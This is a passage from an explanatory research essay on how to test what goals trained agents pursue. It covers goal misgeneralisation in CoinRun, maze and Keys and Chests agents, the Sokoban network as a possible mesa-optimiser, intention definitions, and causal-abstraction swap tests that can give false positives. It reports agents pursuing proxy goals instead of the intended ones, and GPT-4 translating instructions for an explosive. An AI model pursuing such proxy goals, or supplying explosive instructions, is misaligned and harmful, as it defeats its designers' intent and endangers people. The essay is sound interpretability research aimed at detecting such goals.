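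In every successful intervention, all the boxes still ended up on targets. The vectors changed only how the agent got them there, as we would expect if they carry a plan. The choice of which box goes to which target is a subgoal, and Bush and colleagues show an example in which the agent revises that choice while planning. But they inferred the choice from the arrows and didn't identify a separate variable for it.

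In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan of another network with the same architecture without using probes. In one channel, for example, high activation on a square means that a box on that square will move down. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as "path channels" of this sort. When they erased what those channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

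They also edited different groups of channels to try to make the agent take a different next action, and measured how often this worked in 10,000 cases:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |
| Agent paths, using probe directions | 20.7% |

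The agent-path channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which may explain their lower score. But the probe directions did much worse than the channels. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't cause the behaviour. The same could have happened in Craftax, which is another reason not to conclude too much from the failed steering there.

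The most effective edits were to channels that hold only the next action, which is not a goal. Variables close to the output tend to have strong effects on behaviour because little computation remains after them. So redirecting an agent by editing a variable is weak evidence that the variable represents its goal. How far ahead the variable predicts the agent's actions is more informative. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance, which rules out a reflex but doesn't make the plan a goal.

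### Whether the Sokoban network has a goal of its own

In their slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say that, beyond finding plans, they want to tell whether a network is an optimiser and what its true goal is. They present the Sokoban network as a concrete example of a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which might differ from the one its designers trained it on.

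Their evidence for a search is detailed. The network starts pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets and extends them one square at a time. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. The 2025 paper argues that the activations therefore work somewhat like a value function, a measure of how good each move is. The slides use the slightly more cautious phrase "sort of a value function".

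However, this value function doesn't match the reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer path should have a lower value, but the activations don't represent a path's length. Short paths usually win because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The agent therefore behaves as if it prefers short routes, but no variable represents that preference. A swap test for route length would probably fail, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent has no preference for short routes.

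The main goal, getting boxes onto targets, is just as hard to find by swapping, because it is the same in every level. Some channels mark where the targets are, but swapping those would raise the same question as channel 55, since a target square is always a place where a box should go. I think the claim that the network searches internally is well supported. I am less certain what it is searching for, because the experiments described here don't separate the target squares from any proxy that coincided with them in training.

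### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another approach changes the environment and leaves the network alone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines an intention by what the agent would do if the outcome were certain anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

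More formally, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative policy and $U$ the agent's utility. Take a set of outcomes $Y$ and fix them at the values they would have under $\pi$, whichever policy the agent follows. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\,U \mid Y \text{ fixed as under } \pi\,]$$

for some available $\hat\pi$, and no smaller set would do. In other words, once the agent has $Y$ for free, it has no reason to prefer $\pi$ to the alternative. The full definition also allows the guarantee to apply only in some circumstances, so that lucky accidents don't count as intended.

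The rule about smaller sets matters for agents with mixed motives. Suppose a CoinRun agent gains a utility of 1 from the coin and 1 from reaching the end of the level, and loses 0.5 by running. It runs and gets both, for a total of 1.5. If the coin is guaranteed, it still runs, because running gives 1.5 and standing still gives 1. The same is true if reaching the end is guaranteed. Standing still is better only if both are guaranteed, because it then gives 2 and running gives 1.5. Under the definition, the agent intends both outcomes, but a researcher who guaranteed them one at a time would conclude that it intends neither.

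We usually don't know an agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. Again, no smaller set can be enough. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such guarantee and switches policy only when that strictly increases its utility.

Ward and colleagues apply this to the CoinRun experiments. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the standard agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues treat the coin as guaranteed in this case and conclude that the agent didn't intend to get it, because the agent didn't adapt. An agent trained with coins in varied places does change course when the coin is in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They admit that checking every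 possible set of outcomes is infeasible, so they show only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for the standard agent to run to the end.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment differs slightly from the one in the definition. Putting a coin within reach makes it easy to get, whereas the definition requires that the agent will get it whatever it does. In the standard game, collecting the coin also ends the level, so there is no later behaviour to observe. A closer test would credit the agent with the coin, let play continue, and see whether it still runs to the right. The agent would also have to be able to tell from the screen that it had the coin, because otherwise even an agent that cared only about the coin would keep running.

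The test also doesn't show what the standard agent did intend. To find out, a researcher would have to guarantee that the agent reaches the end of the level and check whether it stops running.

A guarantee can also reveal goals that are not places. The Sokoban agent often walks in circles before touching a box. Each extra step gives the network more computation, and the 2024 paper finds that training rewards this behaviour. A researcher can provide the same computation without the circling by showing the network the starting position several times before its first move. If the agent then stops circling, it was circling to get more computation. A swap test whose goal variable is a location could not detect this goal.

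The definition counts subgoals as intended, as well as final goals. A robot that makes coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if it already had them. Guaranteeing each outcome separately can show which is the final goal and which is the subgoal. If the coffee is guaranteed, the robot doesn't need the beans, but if only the beans are guaranteed, it still has to make the coffee.

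Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4, and one result shows how a belief can interfere. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when asked, but refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the added sentence changed its beliefs. Or it may have known all along, and the sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and the maze researchers had the same difficulty with channel 55.

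### Changing how the world works

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a related idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

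$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will choose right. So will a mouse that wants to be on the right-hand square, and one that has a habit of going right. If the mouse knows about each change, altering $p$ and $q$ separates all three:

| What drives the mouse | Normal rules | Cheese usually on the left ($q = 0.1$) | Ice usually reverses the move ($p = 0.25$) |
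|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the cheese | Right | Left | Left |
| Wants the right-hand square | Right | Right | Left |
| Habit of going right | Right | Right | Right |

In CoinRun, an agent could be pursuing the coin, pursuing the end of the level or following the rule "keep moving right". Moving the coin only distinguishes the first possibility from the other two. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to change what the agent's actions do.

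MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turn this into an account of goals in a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. They use "mechanism" to mean the rule that determines a variable, such as how grass responds to water. If a gardener would water less after someone planted grass that needs less water, then the state of the grass is a reason for the watering. They suggest defining a system's goal by which changes of mechanism it adapts to. On this account, a language model that changes its answers to suit the user's politics might have the goal of pleasing the user. An agent has a more coherent goal if its different decisions adapt to the same changes.

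All of this depends on the agent having a chance to adapt. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before the agent settles on a policy from changes made afterwards, when it can no longer choose another. Most trained networks have fixed weights, so they would play a game badly if its controls were reversed. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a trained reinforcement-learning policy generally isn't an agent by their definition, although the policy together with its training process is.

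For goal misgeneralisation, including the training process gives the wrong answer. If designers move the coin and train again, they get an agent that follows the coin, so by this test the training process has the intended goal of reaching the coin. But the designers want to know about the network that the original training produced, which runs to the end of the level instead.

A fixed network can still respond to changes in its input, and one with a memory may adjust during play. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts to its prompt well enough for their definition to apply approximately. The safer claim about the CoinRun networks is only that the researcher is observing how a fixed policy responds to new levels.

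### What the environment can settle, and which environments to choose

Unlike swapping activations, changing the environment needs no alignment map, and it can detect a goal that never varies or a preference that no single variable encodes, such as the Sokoban network's preference for short routes. It also makes a plan fairly easy to tell from a goal. If a researcher blocks the planned route and the agent finds another way to the same place, the place mattered more to the agent than the route.

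But the results cover only the environments the researcher tried. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much can remain unknown as a result, even when we already know the agent's goal. The paper assumes that the agent chooses whatever it expects to be best for that goal, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

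Bellot and colleagues give an example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The system then has to treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. The system might have learned either of two models of the disease, both of which fit the training data exactly. Under one model, treatment 1 would work for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%, while under the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The system's goal is to cure patients in either case, but nobody can tell from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

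They also prove when such uncertainty goes away. In the simplest case, success is all or nothing and the system has no other information about the patient. Let $z$ be the new setting and $P_d(z, \text{success})$ the share of training cases under decision $d$ that had this setting and succeeded. We can be sure that the system won't choose $d^*$ if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z, \text{success}) \;>\; P_{d^*}(z, \text{success}) + \big(1 - P_{d^*}(z)\big)$$

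The left-hand side is the worst the system could expect from $d$, and the right-hand side is the best it could expect from $d^*$. The term in brackets is the share of training cases that did not have the new setting, for which the system might believe anything. In the medical example, that share is 60%. The worst case for treatment 1 is 0.4 and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so we can't exclude either treatment.

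If 95% of training cases had the new setting, the uncertain share would be 5%, and a moderate advantage would be enough to decide the question. For a moved coin in CoinRun, the uncertain share after ordinary training is 100%. Testing on moved coins removes that uncertainty, but not for other kinds of level.

Internal tests could help here, because the uncertainty in the medical example is about the system's beliefs. If a researcher could find where the system represents the effect of each treatment at the fixed blood pressure, a swap might show which of the two models it uses. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some reason to expect the system to represent these effects. It proves that an agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must have a model of its environment encoded in its policy. But the proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and it doesn't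 identify which activations to swap.

Belief and goal can be hard to separate even in CoinRun. We could describe the standard agent as wanting to reach the end of the level, or as wanting the reward and believing that the reward is always at the end. Both descriptions predict that the agent will run past a coin in the middle of a level. Their predictions would differ if the agent could learn from finding no reward at the end, because only an agent that wanted the reward would then have a reason to turn back. But a network with fixed weights and no memory can't learn from that.

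## Goals that nobody listed before the test

The mouse on the icy floor had three possible motives, and changing the odds separated them, but someone had to think of all three first. Causal abstraction has the same requirement. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) points out that the researcher supplies the high-level model and the swaps then test it. If "go to the coin" passes and "go to the end" fails, the researcher has ruled out the end of the level as the goal. Other goals remain possible if nobody listed them, or if they make the same predictions as "go to the coin" on every input tested.

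### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so it couldn't use location as a proxy. For the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem).

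This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted lines, but not if they wanted yellow things. The training reward fits both goals. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent generalised by colour rather than shape, which is the natural reading when the two objects differ in those two ways.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each image from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so they consider the original result relatively weak. The result is still evidence that the agent doesn't simply follow lines, because an agent that did would have gone to the red line whenever it was visible, and so to the gem in at most about half of the runs.

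They then built a simpler game with small mazes and pure colours, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many of them preferred the line when it was green. Neither a preference for yellow nor a preference for lines can explain both results.

The way images are encoded probably explains this. The network receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from the green grid alone. In that grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line used in training, while a red line is dark. An agent that relies on the green grid would prefer the gem to a red line, and a green line to the gem.

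Further tests partly support this account. With a black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. The more an agent preferred green to red, the more it tended to prefer the gem to the red line, but the relationship was weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected (an $R^2$ of 0.56). They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the target. Offered a yellow line or a red gem, these agents also split about evenly. The researchers don't know why, but the agents may have another goal that nobody has listed.

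### Five candidates and two tests

Suppose the high-level model says that the agent steps towards $G$. For the yellow-line agent, a researcher could write down at least five candidates for $G$:

- $G_{\text{both}}$, the position of an object that is yellow and a line
- $G_{\text{line}}$, the position of a line of any colour
- $G_{\text{yellow}}$, the position of a yellow object of any shape
- $G_{\text{red}}$, the position of an object that is bright in the red grid
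- $G_{\text{green}}$, the position of an object that is bright in the green grid

A training maze contains only a yellow line, so all five variables have the same value there and must get the same IIA. Two kinds of test maze are enough to separate them:

| Candidate | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line |
|---|---|---|
| $G_{\text{both}}$ | No preference | No preference |
| $G_{\text{line}}$ | Red line | Green line |
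| $G_{\text{yellow}}$ | Gem | Gem |
| $G_{\text{red}}$ | No preference | Gem |
| $G_{\text{green}}$ | Gem | No preference |

No two rows are the same, so these mazes separate all ten pairs of candidates. A single kind of maze could not do this, because it has only three possible results and there are five candidates. In a swap test, the source would be one of these mazes, and the researcher would check whether the agent heads for where the gem was or where the line was.

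The researcher has to repeat each test, since a lack of preference shows up only as an even split across runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for one object runs into the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treat 80% as a full preference. About 25 runs are usually enough to tell 80% from 50%.

The agents that seem to rely on the green grid don't match any row. They choose the gem in the first maze and the green line in the second. $G_{\text{yellow}}$ and $G_{\text{line}}$ would each predict their choices correctly half the time, and a researcher who looked only at those scores might conclude that the agents have a mixture of the two goals. The pattern of choices suggests a sixth candidate, "whatever looks most like the training line in the green grid", and a seventh that does the same with the red grid. The same two mazes distinguish all seven candidates.

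A result that fits none of the candidate goals is useful because it shows that the list is incomplete. The list may also be incomplete when a candidate passes every test, but then the researcher gets no warning.

### How the comparisons grow

A test that separates $n$ candidate goals must distinguish $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 10 pairs for five candidates and 21 for seven. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects. This took 276 kinds of maze, with 100 runs in each.

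The number of test inputs can grow much more slowly than the number of pairs. If each input has $k$ possible results, separating $n$ candidates takes at least $\log_k n$ inputs. If every pair can be separated by some input, $n-1$ inputs are enough, because each one can be chosen to split at least one group of candidates that the earlier inputs left together. For 24 candidates and three possible results, the minimum is between 3 and 23.

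Suppose the training target has ten features, and an agent might require any one or more of them. There are then 1,023 candidate goals and 522,753 pairs of candidates to tell apart, but ten inputs are enough to separate them all. Each input shows an object that lacks just one of the features, and the agent ignores the object only if it requires that feature. Naming the ten features is therefore harder than running the tests. A researcher who thought only of colour and shape would not have listed the red and green grids.

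Brown and Young also found a way to predict choices without testing every pair. They gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even among objects they had never encountered in training.

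Their agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, unlike the yellow-line agent. Some of the agents had trained on one target and then on another, and their preferences for features of the first target persisted even when the second target lacked those features. A researcher who listed candidate goals using only the last training environment would miss these preferences.

### Keys that open nothing

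A proxy goal can also be a means to the intended one. In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. It earns a reward only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this goal partly because collecting a key happens more often than opening a chest.

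The proxy goal "collect keys" is harder to catch with a swap, because an agent with the intended goal, "open chests", also heads for keys. Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests. The agent needs all three keys to earn the most reward, so the causal models for both goals will often set $G$ to the position of a key. If the researcher swaps in a different key position, both models predict that the agent will go there.

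The two models differ in when the agent stops collecting keys. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, an agent that already has a key for every unopened chest doesn't need any more, and only the key collector would keep setting $G$ to the position of a key. A discriminating pair could use such a moment as its base, but these moments never occur in training, where there are always too few keys to open every chest.

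### Through the wall

In CoinRun, "the end of the level" could mean the end wall or as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goals they didn't list might explain the behaviour in their experiments, but they tested these two against each other by letting the agent walk through the wall. An agent that was trying to reach the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

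The network has a policy output, called the "actor", and a value output, called the "critic", which share most of their layers. During training, the critic's estimates help to improve the actor. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor then moved the agent on to places where the critic's estimate was lower. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned the proxy "move to the wall", and the actor "move right".

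A researcher who tests this network with swaps therefore has to decide which output to check. A variable for the wall's position might control the critic's estimate almost perfectly but have little effect on the agent's movements. "Go to the wall" would then pass a test on the critic's output but fail one on the actor's output, which is the only one that shows where the agent will go.

The 114 out of 114 result is a little weaker than it seems as evidence against the wall being the actor's goal. In training, the level ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to learn to stop there or turn back. It may also not recognise the wall from the other side. The wall features that Hilton and colleagues found in their CoinRun network respond to walls that face left, but the wall faces right when seen from beyond the end of the level. An agent that heads for left-facing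 walls might walk through one and then see no left-facing wall to return to.

### Predictions about the maze network

People who have seen a result easily believe that they expected it. The team that studied the maze network tried to guard against this by having each member record predictions throughout the project. After the first phase of experiments, but before publishing the results, Turner (posting as TurnTrout) invited readers to make predictions too. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* described how the network had been trained and asked how it would behave when the cheese was outside the region where it appeared during training. It also asked readers to assign probabilities to statements about the network's internals.

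One question asked whether the network has a single objective that it plans towards, several goals that are active in different contexts, or "something else weirder". Readers had to give the three options probabilities that added up to 1. One reader gave 80% to the single objective and 5% to something weirder, while another gave them 0.5% and 99%. The third option is good to include in any test of goals because it makes people estimate the probability that the right answer isn't on the list.

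Another question was whether the team could easily steer the agent to a range of places, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing at most 0.01% of the activations. Five readers gave probabilities between 1% and 40%. Editing a single activation often worked, though perhaps not in 75% of mazes. Turner had not recorded his own prediction before trying that edit.

Besides hindsight, TurnTrout mentions that researchers are less likely to publish failed experiments, and promises to share the results whatever they are. Fixing a hypothesis in advance also stops a researcher from adjusting it to fit each result, for example by changing how close to the corner the cheese has to be.

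One reader commented that someone who records a prediction and turns out to be wrong can still explain the error away and keep the assumption behind it. The reader suggested also recording what to expect if the assumption is false. For a test of goals, researchers would record what each rival goal predicts, along with the inputs, the alignment map and the score that would count as a failure. This makes the comparison between the listed goals fairer, but a goal that everyone has overlooked would still be missing from it.

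### Finding candidates in the data

One reply is that researchers don't have to think of every candidate goal themselves. They can use unsupervised methods to find features in a network's activations, as Hilton and colleagues did in CoinRun, or have a program search through many possible high-level models. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used clustering, outlier detection and simple sorting to look for unusual behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line. One highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. No other agent did, and probably nobody would have predicted it.

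Tomaszewski goes further by having a network learn about its own organisation by intervening on its components, with no high-level model from the researcher. The network then predicts the effects of interventions it hasn't tried. In 30 runs with new random seeds, increasing the number of pairwise interventions from 4 to 56 reduced the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. But the results didn't confirm the hypothesis that the method would reliably find components that work in combination. The system was also small and artificial, and predicting what happens when a component is disturbed is much less than identifying a goal.

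These methods can produce candidates that a person would miss, but these candidates need to be tested on new inputs. Suppose a program tries 1,000 useless candidates on 50 discriminating pairs, and each candidate has an independent 50% chance of matching the network on each pair. The best candidate will probably score 72% or more by luck, but its expected score on new pairs is 50%.

The maze team's first regression shows how this can happen with only a few candidates. The team chose four factors by checking which ones improved predictions on 2,000 mazes, then used the same mazes to report prediction accuracy. Peli, who did the team's statistics, later identified one of the four as a statistical artefact.

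New inputs of the same kind may not be enough, either. A feature-finding method given only yellow lines might find a feature that responds to all of them, and that feature would also respond to new yellow lines. To find out whether the feature represents colour, shape or brightness in the green grid, the researcher needs objects that have some of these properties but not others.

A researcher can test a claim about one network by giving it new inputs. Testing a claim about a training method, such as "agents trained on yellow lines follow the green grid", also requires new networks, because agents that differ only in their random seed can learn different goals. If one agent in 512 has an unusual goal, a researcher who trains ten agents has a 98% chance of missing it.

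## Untrained networks that pass the test

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can't be pursuing a goal. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues found alignment maps under which untrained language models pass a swap test perfectly. They also proved that, under five assumptions, such maps exist for any network and any algorithm. A researcher who offers a high IIA as evidence of an agent's goal therefore has to show that the score comes from the network, not the map.

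### A map that contains the answers

In DAS, the alignment map rotates a layer's activations, and the researcher swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Sutter and colleagues let the map be any invertible function $\phi$. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on base and source, the swapped state is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big[\,\phi(h_s)_G\,,\ \phi(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\,\big]$$

where the coordinates labelled $G$ stand for the swapped variable. They prove that some $\phi$ makes the network match the algorithm on every swap between real inputs if:

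- the set of possible inputs is countable, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer
- in every layer, each possible output has some activations that make the network choose it without a tie
- the network has room for the algorithm, with a coordinate for each variable in the right order and at least one to spare in each layer
- the network gives the same answers as the algorithm when nothing is swapped.

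Text and digital images satisfy the first assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though this seems rare.

The proof constructs the map. Suppose a researcher numbers the CoinRun screens used in a test. Each screen produces different activations, so the map can give screen $i$ the coordinates $(i, i)$. The first coordinate, which stands for $G$, identifies the screen, so the researcher can look up the value of $G$ from it, whatever $G$ is.

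Now the researcher swaps the value of $G$ from screen 7 into screen 3. The result is $(7, 3)$. No real screen has these coordinates, because a real screen's two numbers always match. The map can therefore send $(7, 3)$ back to any activations that aren't already in use, including some that make the network choose the action that the high-level model predicts. For every source $s$ and every different base $b$,

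$$\phi^{-1}(s, b) = \text{an unused } h \text{ for which } N(h) = H(b \leftarrow s)$$

where $N(h)$ is the output when the remaining layers run on $h$. The third assumption guarantees that a suitable $h$ exists. Small changes to $h$ leave the output the same, so there are uncountably many to choose from. The test needs only countably many, so every swap can have its own and the map stays invertible. With more variables, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

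Such a map is a lookup table of the high-level model's predictions. For the 81 inputs of the hierarchical equality task, it would have 6,480 entries, one for each pairing of a base input with a different source input. The network only needs to have some activations that lead to each output.

### From random weights to a perfect score

The proof doesn't show that gradient descent can find these maps, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, whose input can be computed from its output, and changed the network's size to vary the map's complexity.

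The first task was hierarchical equality. With rotations, the scores for "both equalities" and "left equality only" fell substantially in the third layer, much as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the non-linear map, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The deeper layers therefore appear to lose the equalities only when the map is restricted to rotations. In a network with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80% for "both equalities" in the best of five runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

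The model with a variable for the identity of the first object still scored about 50%. Sutter and colleagues looked for a violated assumption and didn't find one. They ran the trained network on 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs that produced the same activations. When they trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 examples its accuracy on the training data never exceeded 55%. The map was probably too small to hold such a large table. So the gap between the right algorithm and the wrong one, which made swaps look like a promising test for goals, may partly reflect the size of the map.

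The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The answer is the name that appears only once.

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task, but Sutter and colleagues could use a non-linear map to align the algorithm with the 31-million and 70-million models as well. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size, but lower for the two small models after training. They suggest that small models' activations bunch together late in training, which makes it harder to extract the relevant information with the map.

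They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's performance.

A model that cannot do the task violates the fifth assumption but can still pass the test, because that assumption concerns runs with no swap and IIA is measured on runs with one. When base and source are different inputs, the map can select activations that produce the answer. Researchers should therefore report how often the network agrees with the high-level model when nothing is swapped. If the IIA is much higher than that, some of the answers probably come from the map.

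Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, but one who allows any map can find any variable in any network that meets the assumptions. Researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity between these extremes to accept for a higher score.

### The coin and the end of the level again

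On ordinary CoinRun levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" both predict the actions of an agent that plays well. Where the assumptions hold, an unrestricted map will give both models a perfect score, even if the network contains no goal variable. It will also give a perfect score to models whose variable nobody would call a goal. Suppose the swapped variable is the background colour, and the model predicts a jump if the swap changes the colour and the network's usual action otherwise. An unrestricted map can make the network jump after exactly those swaps that change the colour.

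Discriminating pairs don't solve this problem. Suppose the agent always heads for the end of the level, and the researcher takes sources from levels where the coin has been moved. With one suitable map for both models, "go to the coin" would score zero on these pairs. But an unrestricted map can send each swapped state to activations that produce a step towards the source's coin, so "go to the coin" scores 100% even though it is the wrong goal. Running the agent with the coin moved and no swap would still show that it heads for the end.

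These conclusions depend on whether a convolutional policy network meets the assumptions, which Sutter and colleagues did not test. Four of the five are fairly easy to check for the networks in CoinRun and the maze game:

- A 64×64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of inputs is finite.
- If the network chooses an action on some screen, the activations from that screen produce that action in every layer. The third assumption therefore holds for any action that is ever the network's clear first choice.
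- A model with a single goal variable needs only one coordinate for it and one to spare.
- Agreement without swaps is only approximate, because an agent sometimes makes mistakes or takes a different route from the one the model predicts. As with the small Pythia models, this needn't lower the IIA much.

The remaining assumption, that different screens produce different activations, is the least certain. The proof for transformers doesn't cover convolutional networks. Sutter and colleagues note that networks can lose information through narrow layers or through activation functions that turn every negative number into zero. The maze network's middle layer has 32,768 activations, more than enough for an image of 12,288 numbers, but later layers are often much narrower. The researcher can run the network on many screens and check whether any two produce the same activations, as Sutter and colleagues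 did with random inputs.

The test is slightly more informative if there are collisions. If two screens differ only in where the coin is, and a layer has exactly the same activations for both, no map can make a swap from one screen differ from a swap from the other. "Go to the coin" would then correctly fail in that layer. We should see this result if, as Trinh and colleagues claim, their CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. But a network can keep information about the coin without using it, and "Go to the coin" would then pass under an unrestricted map. So the unrestricted test shows at most that the information is still there.

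### Keeping the map linear

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. The lookup table in the proof is far from linear, and in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a rotation could not match the network perfectly to the algorithm before the network had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly.

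*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, but it describes small recurrent networks that clearly do so when they learn to repeat sequences of symbols. An agent with a memory might also encode its goal non-linearly, and a linear search would then miss it.

Linear maps can also produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that distinguishes between inputs and one that changes the output. The value along the first direction determines how far the map pushes along the second, although the network never connects them.

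A CoinRun network that detects the coin but ignores it could have this problem. Suppose its state contains two numbers. The first is 1 if the coin is on a ledge and −1 if it is on the ground. The second alone determines the action: the character jumps if it is positive and runs if it is negative. On two screens where the end of the level is along the ground, the states are $(1, -0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$, and the character runs on both.

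The researcher takes the ground-coin screen as the base and the ledge-coin screen as the source, and swaps only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$. The source and base differ by $(2, 0)$, and the part of this difference along the diagonal is $(1, 1)$, so

$$h' = (-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)$$

The second number is now positive, so the character jumps, as "go to the coin" predicts. The reverse swap gives $(0, -1.5)$ and the character runs, as the model also predicts. The map is a rotation by 45 degrees, so DAS could find it. But when the network's input contains the ledge coin and no swap is made, the character runs along the ground.

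Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models. They invented a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. When they used a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates, swapping the subject's gender strongly affected whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb. They found a weaker and less consistent effect with rotations alone, although they prove that rotations can also produce such features under stricter conditions.

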